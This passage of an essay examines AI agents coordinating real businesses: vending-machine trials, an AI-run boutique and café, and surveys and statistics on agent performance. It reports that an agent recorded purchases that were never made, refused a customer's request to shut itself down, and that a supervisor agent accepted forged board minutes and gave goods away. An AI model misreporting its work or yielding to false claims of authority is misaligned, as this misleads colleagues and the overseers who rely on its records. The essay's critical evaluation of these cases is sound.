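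The second version had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Seymour Cash as its supervisor. It could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Then the reporter who had negotiated the free goods posted forged minutes of a board meeting, which said the board had suspended Seymour Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the minutes looked fabricated. Seymour Cash at first demanded confirmation from a board member but accepted the minutes after discussing them with Claudius, and everything became free again.

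The first agent detected the fraud, but the agent meant to provide discipline gave in to it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation had filled the context window, making Claudius more likely to lose track of its goals and rules. They also noted that this version had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic sells. A company could have its payment software block any price below cost unless a human approves it, so that it doesn't have to rely on either agent's persistence.

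Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a later trial with about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune, in which an Andon Labs agent called Vendo bought supplies for people attending a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter from the conference hotel that named senior Fortune staff, so it may have been better at resisting false claims of authority. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

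Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, acknowledged that the agent does very well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. This is a serious limitation for a coordinator, whose job is mostly handling many requests at once. The false records are also worse than the late orders, because a colleague who sees an item marked as bought has no reason to act while there is still time.

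Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human. The refusal wasn't necessarily a failure, because one customer out of 25 shouldn't be able to close the shop. The agent's owner must be able to, but Lichtenberg doesn't report that anyone with that authority tried.

### Shops where an agent manages employees

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses with human staff. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs on guaranteed pay. Luna's early mistakes included problems with employees' schedules, according to KTVU's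 *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, on the recommendation of its AI agent, Luna. Humans were involved at nearly every step, although headlines suggested that Luna had acted alone. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. After Luna recommended dismissal, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

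Two months earlier, Petersson had told Fortune that such agents ran real businesses with no human decision-maker. The dismissal doesn't fit that description. Petersson also said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and he took this as evidence against the fear that AI managers would be ruthless. He may be right, but the AI delayed at least partly because it forgot the rules. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the shop's employees were satisfied although it was losing money. Employees can enjoy working for a lenient manager, though perhaps less so when they have to cover for a coworker who arrives late.

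The clearest examples of failed coordination come from the company's café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona gives instructions to human baristas. Mona booked an event for 150 people and did not tell the staff. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, although the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). In both cases, Mona did its own part of the task without coordinating with the other people involved. Mona also sometimes missed the deadline for ordering bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026).

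An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby can step in, but she rarely visits because the experiment is meant to test whether Mona can manage without her. The baristas also have some influence over Mona's decisions. When one of them asked for a sandwich fridge, Mona bought a cheaper cold plate. Mona later agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he pointed out that they spoiled before anyone bought them.

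Reports on the café's finances vary widely with their date. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* covers the first two weeks, when the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. By June, only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained, a loss of 93.8%. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) had attributed much of the spending to one-time setup costs. In November, the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and running the model often cost at least as much as the café earned that day, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

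These losses are poor evidence of how well the AI coordinates work. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, and Andon Labs has no human-managed café with the same budget, menu and street for comparison. A café can also fail because too few people walk past it, even if its deliveries are well organized.

The company also changes the models during the experiments. Mona started on Google's Gemini and was using GPT-5.5 by June. One barista found that it had gone from an easygoing manager to one that checked every box of stock. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a December photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the shop's screen listing Claude Fable 5.2. Each change in effect gives employees a new boss, and comparing the shop's results in May and December would partly mean comparing two models.

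### Salesforce's claim and two surveys

Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies and uses them in its own customer support. The agents answer customers' questions and pass the cases they can't handle to human staff, so their coordination work is mostly routing. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people.

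This is a claim by a seller about its own product, and headcount is a weak measure of how well the agents work. A company can cut its support staff and leave customers waiting longer, and demand for support also falls when customers give up. To judge the agents, we would need to know how many problems they solved for good, how long customers who needed a human waited for one, and how many of the 4,000 jobs would have gone anyway.

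Surveys cover more companies but have their own problems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who work on AI agents and studied 20 cases in more depth. It found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene. An agent booking the lab could easily use all ten to read three requests, check the calendar, check whether each of three engineers is free, compare the plans, make the booking and post the result. With that limit, it could handle one booking but couldn't look after the calendar for a quarter without regular help.

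The limit partly reflects caution. A company may require approval after ten steps because a mistake would be expensive, even if the agent could continue safely. The survey is also a year old, and agents in late 2026 can work for much longer on some tasks, so it is better evidence of how companies set up their agents in 2025 than of what agents can do now.

A 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group found that 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. This figure measures opinion. An executive could call an agent a coworker because it writes in full sentences, because a vendor used the word, or because it takes over a colleague's duties. Even an agent that resembles a coworker may coordinate poorly, so the figure doesn't show whether agents pass on messages in time. Employees who work with the agents every day might also answer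 differently.

### How selective reporting distorts the record

Companies are more likely to publish a pilot that went well, so even accurate reports can make a useless product look good. Suppose 100 companies try a coordinator agent that has no effect on how long teams wait for one another. Waiting times still change for other reasons, and these changes follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only companies whose waiting times fell by at least 10% announce their results, about 16 will announce, with an average improvement of about 15%.

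Timing can add to the problem, because companies tend to look for a new tool after an unusually bad quarter, and the next quarter would probably be better even without one. New businesses also attract curious visitors. In *On Running a Real Business*, an account written in Luna's voice 13 days after Andon Market opened, the agent reports that revenue is growing. Growth is almost inevitable that early for a shop that starts from zero, and the account notes that novelty brings people in only once.

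Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists more than $14,000 in total sales from seven vending machines and states that this figure is not profit. Readers who see only the sales figure could think the machines were doing well even if they were losing money.

Selective reporting can also make agents look worse than they are. Newspapers have more reason to report a free PlayStation than a month of correct crisp orders, and Anthropic's testers were looking for failures. Andon Labs benefits from publicity even when its shops lose money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company. That seems a little harsh, since the company has published embarrassing details that other companies could learn from, although those details also made the shop famous.

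None of these reports includes figures on missed handoffs, the time people spent waiting for answers, or how often someone had to reschedule. The unannounced event and the locked-out delivery driver are missed handoffs, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many events and deliveries Mona arranged correctly. The reports also lack a randomly chosen comparison group like the one in the Copilot trial.

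A company could measure coordination fairly easily. In the lab, it could flip a coin each week to decide whether the agent or the lab manager handles new requests. It would then count the tests that started without something they needed, the hours each team waited for an answer, and the bookings that moved after people had made plans.

A trial in one lab might take too long to give a clear result. If the manager misses four handoffs a month and the agent misses two, the expected totals after six months of each are 24 and 12. A gap at least that large would still appear about one time in 15 if the two were equally good. The company may well replace the model before the year-long trial ends, but with ten similar labs it could collect the same amount of data in about five weeks. It should also record which team got its way in each dispute, because an agent that always gives the disputed week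 to Sales could score very well by answering quickly and never rescheduling anything.
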